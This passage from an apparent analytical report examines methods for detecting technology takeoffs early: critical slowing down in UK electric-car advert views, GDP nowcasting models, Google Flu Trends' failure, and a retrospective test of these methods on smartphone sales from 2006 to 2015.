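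I would not rely heavily on that reversal, because it comes from 30 markets and a chain of three estimated equations, and a single unusual market such as turbojets can change the result. The order of events is more useful to an observer. Patent applications grew faster before the surge of firms than after it, and the surge of firms came before the surge in sales.

But an observer could not have measured all of this as it happened. Bayus and colleagues counted only the patent applications that later led to patents, and nobody knows which those are until years afterwards. They averaged entry over the slow years before the takeoff, so the full average could not be calculated until the takeoff had begun. Only the raw number of firms in a trade directory was available at the time.

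Like the household goods in *Will It Ever Fly?*, all 30 innovations were successes that the researchers chose in hindsight. Bayus and colleagues defend this by noting that the vacuum cleaner took off 23 years after launch, so anyone compiling the list in 1925 would have counted it as a failure. They also ran a statistical test for selection bias and found none, but it only compared slower and weaker takeoffs with faster and stronger ones among the same 30 successes. The test therefore could not show how often dozens of firms enter a market that never takes off, which an investor who sees many new firms would most want to know.

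### Slower recovery from shocks

Both kinds of study discussed so far need yearly sales figures and data on similar past products. Ecologists and climate scientists have a method that needs neither. It uses an effect called critical slowing down to look for signs that a system's current state is becoming less stable.

In a car market where petrol cars dominate, a fuel shortage might send shoppers to look at electric cars for a few days. They then go back to petrol cars because these are cheaper, more familiar and easier to refuel. As those advantages weaken, the market takes longer to return to its usual state after each disruption. At a tipping point, they no longer pull the market back, and a small push is enough to move it to a new state in which electric cars dominate.

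Often there are no clean shocks to time, only daily noise, but the same slowing shows up in the noise. Let x be the gap between today's figure and its trend. A simple model of the next day is

x tomorrow = α × x today + a random shock

The coefficient α is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the fraction of today's gap that is left tomorrow. It is close to 0 when the pull back to normal is strong and close to 1 when that pull is nearly gone. After n days a fraction αⁿ of a shock remains, which gives the recovery time. The variance of x, which measures how widely the figure swings around its trend, equals the variance of the daily shocks divided by (1 − α²).

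| Lag-1 autocorrelation (α) | Days to recover three-quarters of a shock | Variance, as a multiple of the daily shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | 69 | 25 |

Researchers estimate α and the variance on a moving window. For example, they calculate both from the first two years of daily figures, then move the window forward a day and recalculate. If both rise over time, the system may be approaching a tipping point, but either can also rise for other reasons, such as shocks that grow larger or last longer.

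### Electric-car adverts in Britain

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, tried this on a market. Auto Trader, Britain's largest car-selling website, gave them daily view counts for each advert from the start of 2018 to July 2023, and they calculated the share of views that went to fully electric cars. About 94% of the adverts on a given day were for used cars, so the results are mostly about the second-hand market.

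Five times in that period the share spiked at least three standard deviations above its trend:

- in February 2020, when the government announced a ban on new petrol cars from 2035
- in November 2020, when it brought the ban forward to 2030
- in September 2021, when a shortage of lorry drivers led to panic buying of fuel
- in March 2022, when fuel prices jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine
- in June 2022, when fuel prices spiked again

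The researchers counted the days, for each spike, until the share had fallen three-quarters of the way back to its earlier level. The number of days rose more than sixfold between the second spike and the fifth.

They also subtracted a smoothed trend and calculated the autocorrelation and variance of the remaining noise on a moving two-year window. Both rose. They measured how consistently each rose with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a series that always rises, −1 for one that always falls and 0 for one with no overall trend. It was 0.76 for autocorrelation and 0.89 for variance. They then shuffled the daily figures at random 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce trends as strong, which gave p-values of 0.016 for autocorrelation and below 0.001 for variance.

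When the researchers split the adverts by price, the share of views for electric cars at £10,000 to £20,000 began to rise sharply in December 2022. Both indicators had already risen, particularly from mid-2021, which would be a lead of about eighteen months. But most of the trends in individual price bands were not statistically significant, especially for autocorrelation, and the researchers found the turning points afterwards by running a change-point test on the whole series.

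Lennart Baumgärtner, one of the referees, pointed out in a published report that five return times with no error bars can't establish a trend. Boulton and colleagues acknowledged this in the final version. The sixfold rise also comes from comparing different kinds of shock. The second was a government announcement and the fifth was a jump in fuel prices. An announcement is news for a few days, while high prices can last for weeks, so interest in electric cars would have faded more slowly after the fifth even if petrol cars had lost none of their hold. The researchers argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own spike controls for such differences, but that corrects for the height of a shock and not for how long it lasts.

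Baumgärtner's second objection was to the moving window. One spike affects every two-year window that contains it, so neighbouring estimates are nearly identical, and shuffling the data may be a poor test of significance because it removes the autocorrelation. The reply was that the shuffling is meant to destroy the memory in the series, to show what trends could occur by chance, and that the trends held up with other window lengths and after filtering out the spikes. This does not fully answer him, because a market with steady memory might produce the same trends, and the shuffled series cannot rule that out because they have no memory. Five and a half years of data also contain fewer than three non-overlapping two-year windows, which is very little evidence for a trend.

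The other referee, Gianluca Grimalda, thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch to electric cars from a handful of slow recoveries, because nobody had studied enough similar markets to know what such recoveries normally lead to. He suggested adding share prices, company investment and Google searches in a dashboard. Boulton and colleagues toned down their claim that some price bands had already tipped, and accepted that some rises in fuel prices had produced no spike in views.

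There were also simpler ways to see this change coming. The share of Auto Trader enquiries that were about electric cars doubled from 3.5% in 2022 to 7% in 2023. Sales of new electric cars had jumped in 2020, many of them on three-year leases, so anyone who knew the lease length could have predicted that many used electric cars would reach the market in 2023 and push prices down. Both happened, and the researchers think this plausibly drove the upturn in views.

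### Car sales in Europe and China

Members of the same group then studied new car sales in 32 countries from 2016 to 2023, in a paper published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. According to the University of Exeter's summary, *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*, the number of electric and plug-in hybrid cars doubled every 1.5 years overall, every year in China, every 1.3 years in the EU and every 1.7 years in the United States. Sales of conventional cars began to decline around 2019 and kept falling after the pandemic.

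The early signal was that fluctuations in the market share of conventional cars grew larger and slower in the years before the pandemic, as critical slowing down predicts. The researchers conclude that the shift in Europe and China is now self-propelling. They also point to a growing variety of electric models and a shrinking variety of conventional ones. Their model predicts that electric cars will cost the same as conventional ones in Europe and China between 2025 and 2028.

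This is better evidence than the adverts because it uses purchases and because the rise in electric cars did continue. It is less impressive as an early warning. The signal appeared just before the pandemic, at about the time conventional sales started to fall, so someone running the calculation in 2019 would have gained little time over someone watching sales. In practice, the researchers published the result years later, using data that ran to 2023.

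The United States shows why a growth rate alone is not enough to detect a takeoff. Electric-car sales there were also doubling in under two years, but newmobility.news' *The point of no return* reports that they fell 28% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, after the federal government withdrew its purchase incentives. The researchers had not claimed that the American market had tipped, but a rule based on doubling times would have flagged it along with the other two. Testing whether critical slowing down reliably distinguishes markets that have tipped from those that have not would require many more markets, including ones where electric cars never caught on.

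### What a technology needs for this method to work

First, there has to be an incumbent product with a stable market share, as petrol cars had. When a product creates its own market, as the video recorder did, there is nothing to measure before it arrives. Second, there should be separate evidence that the market has two stable states, because autocorrelation can rise without a tipping point. Boulton and colleagues relied on evidence from Norway, where electric cars had already taken over.

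The data have to be frequent compared with the recovery time. If α is 0.9 a day, only 4% of a shock is left after a month, so monthly figures would be almost uncorrelated from one month to the next. Car adverts suit the method because people look at them daily and for free, whereas they buy a car once in several years. The drawback is that views don't measure purchases.

Noise can give early warning of a tipping point only if shocks keep coming, preferably similar ones, while the underlying pressure builds slowly. If a government banned petrol cars overnight, the market would tip without that warning.

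AI agents meet these conditions only in part. The incumbent would be work that people do without agents, and a firm or software platform could record daily what share of its tasks agents handle. Outages and temporary discounts would serve as shocks. The release of a better model would not, because it changes the product permanently, and users who stay with it may have found it more useful. If such releases come every few months, the pressure on the incumbent doesn't build slowly either. A two-year window also needs two years of daily records before it gives its first reading, and several more years before anyone could identify a trend.

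## Nowcasting and what it can see

A takeoff rule that uses yearly sales can confirm a takeoff only after the year has ended. Central banks have a similar problem with gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimates only after a quarter has ended. The Atlanta branch of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, runs GDPNow, a statistical model that estimates growth during the quarter and updates its estimate six or seven times a month. On 25 November 2026, with more than a month of the fourth quarter left, *GDPNow* (2026) estimated that quarter's growth at 2.9%.

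Someone watching for a takeoff in AI agents would also want a nowcast. Official surveys of firms are slow, but records of what firms pay AI suppliers come out quickly.

### From two hundred series to one estimate

The simplest nowcasts use bridge equations, which are regressions that predict a quarterly figure from monthly data on the same thing. GDPNow splits GDP into 13 components and predicts each one from the kind of monthly data the BEA will use. Some of these monthly series track the official figures very closely. For example, monthly construction figures have had a correlation of 0.97 with official investment in business buildings since 1985 (Higgins 2025, *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*).

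Other nowcasts use many series that are only loosely related to the target. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, used about 200 monthly series on the US economy, published in 35 releases a month. Their data began in 1982 and covered only about 90 quarters of GDP, far too few to estimate a separate effect for each series. The data also had what they call a "jagged edge". In the middle of a month, some business surveys already cover that month, industrial production stops at the previous month, and other series are two months behind.

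To deal with the number of series, they assumed that two hidden factors drive most of what the series have in common:

x = μ + λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + ξ

Here x is one monthly series, μ is its average, f₁ and f₂ are the factors, and ξ is movement specific to that series. The loadings, λ₁ and λ₂, measure how strongly the series responds to each factor. The model attributes most of a fall to the factors when employment, orders and retail sales all fall together, but treats most of it as noise when only one of them falls.

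The estimation has two steps. The first step drops all data after the last month for which every series has a value. It then estimates the factors with principal components, which are weighted averages of the series that capture as much of their common movement as possible. Ordinary regressions on these components give the loadings, the size of each series' noise and how the factors change from month to month.

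The second step adds the recent months back with a Kalman smoother. It predicts each month's factors from the previous month's, then corrects the prediction using whatever figures are available. Less noisy series get more weight. A missing figure is treated as infinitely noisy, so it gets no weight and doesn't change the predicted factors. Finally, a regression of GDP growth on the factors turns them into a nowcast.

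Each new release changes the nowcast only as far as it surprises the model:

change in nowcast = weight × (published figure − figure the model expected)

Economists call the difference between a released figure and the model's forecast of it the "news". A terrible employment report therefore doesn't change the nowcast if the model already expected it. But when manufacturing surveys and trade figures came in worse than expected in the week to 7 July 2023, the New York Fed's nowcast fell by 0.6 percentage points.

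How much a data release improves a nowcast depends largely on its timing. Giannone and colleagues found that the biggest improvement came from a group of releases that included the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, which covers the current month. Industrial production measures output much more directly but added nothing, because earlier releases had already supplied the same information.

In a test on 1995 to 2004, the model's mean squared error early in the second month of a quarter was 0.91 times that of a naive forecaster who always predicts average growth, so its typical error was only about 5% smaller. The ratio for professional forecasters was 0.94. When forecasting any later quarter, the model did worse than the naive forecaster. In the first month of a quarter, when almost no data about that quarter exist, even the nowcast was worse than assuming average growth.

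Mixed-frequency regressions leave out the factors and put monthly figures directly into an equation for quarterly growth:

GDP growth = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + error

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the same indicator in the first, second and third months of the quarter. Daily data would need about 90 such coefficients, so some versions force the weights to follow a smooth curve with only two or three parameters. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, reviews a test of one mixed-frequency model on data from 1985 to 2011. Its typical error was up to 22% smaller than that of a model using only past GDP growth. Most of the gain came from a few quarters of recession, when the improvement reached almost 60%.

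### Weighting a fast series against a slow one

As an invented example, suppose an official survey found that 20% of firms used some technology in September, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. In the past the share has risen by an average of 1 point a month, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The projection for December is 23%. Its variance is 1 for the survey plus 1 for each of the three months since, or 4, so its standard error is 2 points.

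In early January a payments company estimates from its customers' records that the share was 27% in December, with a standard error of 4 points and so a variance of 16. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance. That gives 0.25 for the projection and 0.0625 for the payments figure, so the projection gets 80% of the weight:

nowcast = 0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 27% = 23.8%

The standard error of the nowcast is 1.8 points, slightly lower than the projection's. The payments figure was 4 points higher than expected and had a weight of 20%, so it raised the nowcast by 0.8 points. If a year had passed since the survey instead of three months, the projection's variance would be 13 and the payments figure would have a weight of 45%.

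Suppose the share really jumped to 33% in December, ten points above the projection, and then kept rising by 1 point a month. The payments figures would show the jump at once, apart from their noise, but the nowcast would pick up only 2 of the 10 points in the first month and about half after three monthly figures. It discounts the jump because the share had never moved like that before. A forecaster could give the payments figures more weight, but would then react to more jumps that were only noise.

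The weights also assume that errors in the payments figures are random. If the company's customers are mostly technology firms, its figure will be too high every month, and more months of data will not correct the error.

### Nowcasts in 2008 and 2020

The New York Fed's *Just Released* (2019) reconstructed what its model would have shown from 2002 to 2015, using the data publicly available on each weekday. At the end of August 2008, the nowcast for the fourth quarter was still quite strong. It fell below zero in mid-October, a month after Lehman Brothers failed. That was six weeks before the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun and more than three months before the BEA's first figure for the quarter, but more than ten months after the recession began.

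The nowcast showed the recovery in the same way. Siliverstovs reports that the reconstructed nowcast for the third quarter of 2009 rose from −1.76% at the end of May to 5.1% at the end of October. The committee took another year to announce that the recession had ended in June 2009.

The table gives growth at an annual rate, as is usual in the United States. When the change over a quarter is small, the annual rate is roughly four times that change. The first row comes from the model the New York Fed designed in 2015, and the other two come from its 2023 replacement.

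| Quarter | Final nowcast | First official figure | Later official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, fourth | −3.6% | almost the same | −8.4% |
| 2020, second | −36.6% | −32.9% | −31.4% |
| 2020, third | 24.9% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

In 2008 the nowcast matched the first official figure, and both missed more than half of the fall. The model could not have done better, because its early input data also understated the fall.

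The pandemic was a harder test. According to Siliverstovs, the nowcasts of early March 2020 gave no sign of a severe recession, and a strong signal came only from mid-April. By then it was widely known that governments had closed much of the economy. The model had no input for government orders, so it could reflect them only after their effects reached the monthly statistics.

The New York Fed stopped publishing its nowcast in September 2021 because wild swings in the data had made the model hard to estimate, according to *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023). The replacement model allows for outliers and changes in volatility. When it was run on 2020 data, its growth estimate fell to −143.1% in early May, after the April employment figures. An economy cannot shrink by more than 100%, but the model's equations don't impose that limit. The estimate recovered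 to a reasonable −36.6% by the end of July.

The probability bands around these estimates were much too narrow, because they were based on the size of past errors and no earlier period resembled 2020. At the end of the second quarter, the band meant to contain the true figure 68% of the time was 2.8 points wide, and the final nowcast missed by 3.7 points. For the third quarter, the band was 2.7 points wide and the nowcast missed by 8.2.

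Even these results overstate how well the new model would have done at the time, because it includes a "COVID" factor that is active only from March to September 2020. The first sign of recession in the rerun came on 1 April, when the New York Fed switched on that factor, which nobody could have specified in advance. *Real-Time Real Economic Activity* (2020) argues for this reason that a credible test requires nowcasts produced and stored at the time, rather than old data fed into a new model. The paper applies this standard to an index of business conditions that has had such a record since late 2008.

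### Accuracy in ordinary times

Siliverstovs compared the New York Fed's nowcasts from 2002 to mid-2020 with forecasts based on the historical average growth rate. During recessions the nowcasts' mean squared error was about 90% lower, partly because a forecast of average growth is far off in any recession. During expansions it was 72% higher at 20 weeks before the official release and 28% higher at 10 weeks, and the two became about equal only in the last four weeks. This pattern suits someone looking for turning points, because the nowcast is most useful when conditions change, though it is noisier the rest of the time.

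Despite that noise, nowcasts don't necessarily raise more false alarms than expert forecasters do. On the first business day after each month ends, *Nowcasting Recession Risk* (2024) estimates the risk of recession from economic and financial data. It identified downturns about as well as a survey of professional forecasters and was better at recognising expansions.

GDPNow has a longer record of stored estimates. The Atlanta Fed reports that GDPNow's last estimates before the official release missed by an average of 0.77 percentage points for quarters from 2011 to mid-2025, and it sees no compelling evidence that the model beats professional forecasters. The largest miss since 2020 came in the first quarter of 2025, when huge gold imports distorted the trade figures that the model uses. Higgins, who created GDPNow, introduced a gold-adjusted version in March, more than a month after the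 first nowcast for that quarter, but it also missed by a notable margin.

The official GDP figure is also revised. The BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4%, but the second estimate a month later was 4.3% (Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, 2026). That revision is larger than GDPNow's average error.

The newest nowcasters are AI agents. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour before their official release. They ran the test live for six months because the models may have memorised past figures in training. They scored each model across all the indicators by how well its estimates explained the stock market's reaction to the releases. The best of the four, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists, although results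 varied widely between indicators. Stronger models have come out since, but six months is too short to show how agents perform at turning points.

### Search data and Google Flu Trends

People often search for a product before they buy it, and Google can count searches within days. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Choi and Varian (2011) tested whether search data helps estimate sales at American car dealers. Their baseline predicted each month's sales from sales in the previous month and in the same month a year earlier. Adding searches in the truck and car insurance categories from the first full week of the month reduced the average error from 6.34% to 5.66% overall, and from 8.86% to 6.96% during the recession of 2007 to 2009.

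Adding search data to estimates of new claims for unemployment benefits raised the average error from 3.37% to 3.68%. During the recession, however, it lowered the error from 3.98% to 3.44%. It also lowered the error at all four turning points that Choi and Varian marked on the series, though at one of them by less than 1%.

These results agree with Siliverstovs's finding that extra data help most when conditions change. But Choi and Varian marked the turning points in hindsight, and they picked the car categories because these improved the fit over the whole period. For consumer confidence in Australia, their automatic selection method picked searches about crime and justice, which they couldn't explain. They claimed only that search data may help predict the present.

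Google Flu Trends shows how such a link can fail. The service estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness, a figure the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes about two weeks late. Its developers searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. With that many candidates, some will match by chance. If one unrelated term in 100,000 fit well, there would be 500 of them. The developers noticed and removed terms about high-school basketball, whose season overlaps with the flu's. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the winter season, and Google revised the model.

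The revised model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks after mid-August 2011. It was more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. The CDC's own figures from three weeks earlier would have been more accurate.

News stories that scared healthy people into searching may explain part of the error, but the error lasted more than two years, and the service had held up during earlier flu scares. Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in illness. Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Google never published the search terms the service used.

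The searches did contain useful information. Over the test period, the average error was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for a model using only delayed CDC data. A model that used both, and corrected for Google's recent errors, reduced the error to 0.232. In *Twitter* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who had analysed the failure, stressed that its problems are not inherent to such data. But the correction was possible only because the CDC kept publishing a reliable figure every week.

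### What a new technology lacks

A nowcast needs a target series with enough history to estimate how the fast data relate to it. GDP has that history. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) uses GDP figures as first published, going back to 1947, a period with 12 recessions. For a new technology, the official series may consist of a few survey results from the years of slow adoption, and the US survey of firms' AI use already has a break. If the target comes out once a year, a forecaster can't correct the fast data against it every week, as flu forecasters can. The record also contains no earlier takeoff of the same technology, so nobody can estimate how the fast series behave during one.

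The link between the fast series and the target also has to stay stable, and a takeoff tends to change it. A model fitted to years when each firm spent about the same on agents will overestimate the number of new adopters if total payments later rise because the same firms are running more tasks. If a supplier adds agents to an existing subscription, the number of users can rise without any change in payments. Google changed its search engine while the flu model was running, and AI companies change their products and prices at least as often.

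The Kalman smoother handles missing months well, but it does not solve this problem because it uses fixed loadings estimated from past data. The loadings can be allowed to drift, but the model then has even more to estimate from the same few data points.

A nowcast of agent adoption could still be useful because official surveys are slow. If a survey measured adoption every autumn and published the results the following March, a takeoff that began in January 2027 would first appear in the results in March 2028. A monthly nowcast that needed three months of data to separate the jump from noise would show it in April 2027, eleven months earlier. Rapid growth in the household products that Golder and Tellis studied lasted eight years on average, so a supplier that took two years to build a data centre would still have most of the growth ahead of it once the data centre opened.

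But even a perfect nowcast would have shown no sign of the coming takeoff in December 2026, because its inputs record what firms have already bought or done, and before a takeoff they have not yet done anything unusual. A supplier that wants its data centre ready when the takeoff starts needs a series that moves before adoption does.

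## Would the methods have flagged smartphones early?

Smartphones are a useful first test because research firms published worldwide sales every quarter during the takeoff. People had been buying smartphones with keyboards and email for years before Apple launched the iPhone in June 2007, and the first Android phone came out in October 2008.

| Year | Smartphones sold worldwide (millions) | Growth |
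|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 64 | 63% |
| 2007 | 122 | not comparable |
| 2008 | 139 | 14% |
| 2009 | 172 | 24% |
| 2010 | 297 | 72% |
| 2011 | 472 | 58% |
| 2012 | 680 | 44% |
| 2013 | 968 | 42% |
| 2014 | 1,245 | 28% |
| 2015 | 1,424 | 14% |

The 2006 figure comes from *64 million smart phones shipped worldwide in 2006* (2007), by the research firm Canalys. The rest come from a larger firm, Gartner, which published each total early the following year. The totals for 2007 to 2011 appear in PalmInfocenter's *Worldwide Smartphone Sales Grew 3.7% Last Quarter* (2009), THE Journal's *Android Climbs to No. 2 Smart Phone Slot* (2011) and Engadget's *Gartner reports Apple top among smartphone vendors* (2012), and those for later years are in Gartner's releases (2014, 2015 and 2016).

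Revisions to sales figures hardly matter here. Gartner first put 2013 sales at 967.8 million phones and a year later at 969.7 million. The definition of a smartphone matters more. RCR Wireless' *Nokia leads in smartphones, Linux rising* (2007) reports that ABI Research counted 71 million for 2006, which is 11% more than Canalys did. In 2008 Gartner left out new touchscreen phones that ran their makers' own software. Comms Business' *Worldwide smartphone sales grew 16% in 2Q 2008* quotes a Gartner analyst blaming those phones for part of the slowdown in smartphone sales.

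Sales also overstate adoption, because people replace their phones. comScore's *2012 Mobile Future in Focus* (2012) found that nearly 42% of US mobile subscribers used a smartphone at the end of 2011. The share passed half during 2012, according to comScore's next annual report, and reached 65% at the end of 2013.

The change was obvious by 9 February 2011, when *Mobile sales up 32 percent last year* (2011) reported that smartphone shipments had passed those of personal computers for the first time and that smartphone sales had grown 72% in 2010. A stricter test could date the change to February 2014, when Gartner announced that smartphones had outsold simpler phones over a full year. That would add 36 months to every lead time.

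### A curve fitted to sales up to 2009

An analyst in February 2010 could have plotted growth against level to find the ceiling, using Gartner's new total for 2009. The plot needs an estimate of all smartphones sold before 2007. Symbian, the operating system on most early smartphones, had shipped on 110 million phones by then, according to *Recommendations For Smartphone Project Success* (Wood, 2007). ABI's estimate that Symbian had 73% of the market, given in All About Symbian's *Symbian market share analysis*, implies that about 150 million smartphones had been sold by then.

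Smartphone sales in 2007 were 82% of all the smartphones sold before that year. The figure fell to 51% in 2008 and 42% in 2009. Plotted against those earlier totals, a straight line through the three points reaches zero at about 670 million phones. People had bought 584 million by the end of 2009, so an analyst using this line would have concluded that the market was 88% of the way to its ceiling and that sales had peaked in 2008. Cumulative sales passed 670 million before the middle of 2010, and by 2015 people were buying more than twice that number every year. Many of those phones were replacements, but the curve was fitted to total sales, so they still count against its forecast.

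The guess about early sales makes little difference. Starting from 110 million gives a ceiling of 535 million, below what had already been sold, and starting from 180 million gives 776 million.

Bass's own regression gives no ceiling from the same figures. On a Bass curve, the yearly growth rate of new adoption can only fall, but smartphone sales growth rose from 14% to 24%. An analyst could have read this as a second adoption curve overlapping the first, but a rebound from the recession was a simpler explanation and would have looked much the same. *Global crisis hits smartphone sales* (2009) reports that growth had dropped to 3.7% in the last quarter of 2008, the slowest since Gartner began tracking smartphones in 2003.

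### Two generations in one series

The fit fails because the sales figures up to 2009 mostly cover older phones. Gartner's tables by operating system show that the new phones had only a small share of the market.

| Year | Symbian (millions) | BlackBerry (millions) | iPhone and Android (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 77.7 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| 2008 | 72.9 | 23.1 | 12.1 |
| 2009 | 80.9 | 34.3 | 31.7 |
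| 2010 | 111.6 | 47.5 | 113.8 |
| 2012 | at most 47.2 | 34.2 | 581.8 |

iPhones and Android phones made up 9% of smartphone sales in 2008 and 18% in 2009. They then supplied two-thirds of the growth in 2010. A single curve for all smartphones in those years therefore averages one generation that was levelling off with another that was more than doubling every year.

Symbian's sales alone looked like an S-curve near its ceiling. Shipments rose from 2.0 million phones in 2002 to 51.7 million in 2006 and 77.3 million in 2007, the last figure from Engadget's *Give up* (2008). Gartner then recorded a 6% fall in sales for 2008. Applying the same straight-line method to 2006 through 2008 gives a ceiling of about 290 million phones, 260 million of which had already shipped. An analyst in March 2009 could reasonably have concluded that smartphones were a mature product for business users and enthusiasts.

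That fit was wrong even about Symbian, which sold another 190 million phones in the next two years. Owners replaced their phones, and Nokia, its main backer, moved Symbian into cheaper models. Symbian's sales therefore peaked in 2010, although its market share had fallen from 64% to 38% in three years.

Norton and Bass's model for successive generations is meant for this situation, but in February 2010 the new generation had only three yearly figures, and the first covered half a year. They show very rapid growth and no sign of a ceiling. The analyst would also have had to decide which phones belonged to which generation, and experts disagreed about that. Litchfield, in *Some Smartphone Show Significant Statistics*, set aside the question of whether the iPhone was a true smartphone. Weintraub (2010), in *The pros weigh in*, instead questioned Symbian's status, calling it in many cases "barely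 a smartphone OS".

### The takeoff threshold

Golder and Tellis's threshold curve does not extend to a product that already sells more than 100 million units a year worldwide. A reasonable substitute is 45% yearly growth, which they found typical of products in the rapid-growth phase.

On yearly sales, this threshold gives a signal in February 2011, when Gartner reported 72% growth for 2010. The change became obvious that same day, so the lead time is zero. Quarterly sales give a lead time of nearly nine months. Growth was 41.1% in the last quarter of 2009, just below the threshold, and 48.7% in the first quarter of 2010, which Gartner announced on 19 May 2010, according to eWeek's *Android, RIM, Apple Pushed Best Smartphone Quarter Since 2006* (2010). Part of that growth came from comparison with a quarter deep in the recession. But the 54.3 million phones sold also beat the 53.8 million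 sold in the previous Christmas quarter, which a weak previous year can't explain.

The same threshold had already given a signal in 2006. Smartphone shipments rose 75.5% in the first half of that year, according to PalmInfocenter's *Gartner Report Highlights Growing Smartphone Market*, and in February 2007 Canalys reported 63% growth for the full year. By early 2009 growth had fallen to the lowest on record. The 2006 signal counts as a false alarm under the 24-month limit that Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart used for currency crises. It did detect real growth in Symbian phones, but a supplier who built for a mass market in 2007 would have waited three years for that market to arrive.

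Sales by platform give a much earlier signal. Gartner's March 2009 release shows that iPhone sales rose 246% in 2008. Apple had sold the phone for only half of 2007, but sales still rose 112% between the Christmas quarters of 2007 and 2008. The lead time from March 2009 is 23 months.

The methods would also have had to pick the right platform, because some that grew fast later declined. BlackBerry sales grew 97% in 2008 from a much larger base, to twice the iPhone's sales. They doubled again by 2010, then fell to 18.6 million in 2013 and 7.9 million in 2014. Windows Phone, Microsoft's later system, would have set off the alarm in February 2014, when Gartner reported that its sales had risen 82% to 30.8 million. Its sales grew only 14% in 2014, and in the last quarter of 2015 they were 58% lower than a year earlier.

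Forecasters would also have had to choose which region to treat as the leading one. North American smartphone sales grew 69% in 2008 while world sales grew 14%, and Gartner reported both figures in a release whose headline was the slowest growth it had ever recorded. Treating North America as the leading region would have given a signal 23 months early. But Japan had been the largest smartphone market in the first half of 2006, with 33% of world sales, and by the end of 2008 Gartner was blaming Japan's weak phone market for part of Symbian's decline.

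### Prices, makers and use

Average handset prices gave no clear signal. Gartner described rapidly declining smartphone prices in 2006, before the false alarm. In the third quarter of 2009, a few months before growth picked up, average prices for all phones were flat, according to Comms Business' *Grey market and destocking drive worldwide mobile sales*. The handset price was probably the wrong measure. Gartner analyst Roberta Cozza, explaining the weak end to 2008, said the data plans sold with smartphones were still unaffordable for most consumers. A proper price series would add two years of data charges to the handset price after the carrier's discount.

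The entry of new makers, which Agarwal and Bayus found was the best predictor of takeoff, did better. In October 2009, Gartner analyst Ken Dulaney expected as many as 40 Android phone models to ship in 2010 (MacRumors, *Android to Surpass iPhone in Market Share by 2012*, 2009). Gartner also expected every major PC maker to have announced smartphone plans by the end of that year. Counting from October, the lead time is 16 months.

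But a count of models alone would have misled the observer. Symbian had 141 models from eight makers in 2007, more than three times what Dulaney expected for Android, and its sales fell the next year. The arrival of firms from outside the existing market is closer to what Agarwal and Bayus measured, but Gartner expected little from those firms. PC makers other than Apple had together held under 1% of smartphone sales for years. Gartner doubted that any of them would pass 2% in the next three years, but Lenovo reached 3.2% in 2012.

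Usage data would have separated the generations of smartphones better than sales data did. Weintraub noted in September 2010 that Symbian and BlackBerry phones barely appeared in two firms' smartphone web-browsing statistics, despite their large share of sales. Their owners had bought smartphones but used them as ordinary phones, so adoption was high but intensity of use was low. He wrote this only five months before the change was obvious, but an observer could have checked the browsing figures earlier.

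Mobile data traffic and app downloads could give false alarms, because both can rise quickly while adoption is flat. App downloads also had no history to compare against, since Apple opened its App Store only in July 2008, and a 45% threshold means little for a series that starts at zero.

### What the professional forecasters expected

Gartner's analysts predicted the smartphone takeoff before their own sales figures showed it. In November 2009, when the latest quarter was up only 12.8%, they forecast that the market would grow 48% in 2010, according to *Mobile phone sales rise in 3rd quarter* (2009). The forecast was too low, since the market grew 72%, but it predicted a sharp acceleration 15 months before everyone could see it.

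They were much less successful at predicting which platforms would win.

| Forecast | Total sales (millions), forecast and actual | Platform shares forecast | Actual shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2009, for 2012 | 525, 680 | Symbian 37%, Android 18% | Symbian under 7%, Android 66% |
| Gartner, September 2010, for 2014 | 876, 1,245 | Symbian 30%, Android 30% | Symbian under 1%, Android 81% |
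| IDC, March 2011, for 2015 | not given | Android 45%, Windows Phone 21% | Android 81%, Windows Phone 1% |
| Gartner, April 2011, for 2015 | not given | Android 49%, Windows Phone 20% | Android 81%, Windows Phone 1% |

The 2009 forecast is from IT World Canada's *Symbian, Android to lead smart phone OS race in ’12*, the 2010 one from LinuxDevices' *Gartner* (2010), and the two from 2011 from Global Nerdy (2012). The actual 2015 shares are for the last quarter of that year. In 2010, IDC, another large research firm, also forecast that Symbian would lead in 2014, with Android on a quarter of all smartphones. Engadget's *In 2011, Gartner made this hilarious prediction about the iPhone* (2015) compared Gartner's 2011 forecast with IDC's figures for the third quarter of 2014, when Windows Phone had a 2.9% share. Pyramid Research, a smaller firm, had predicted nearly 40% for Windows Phone.

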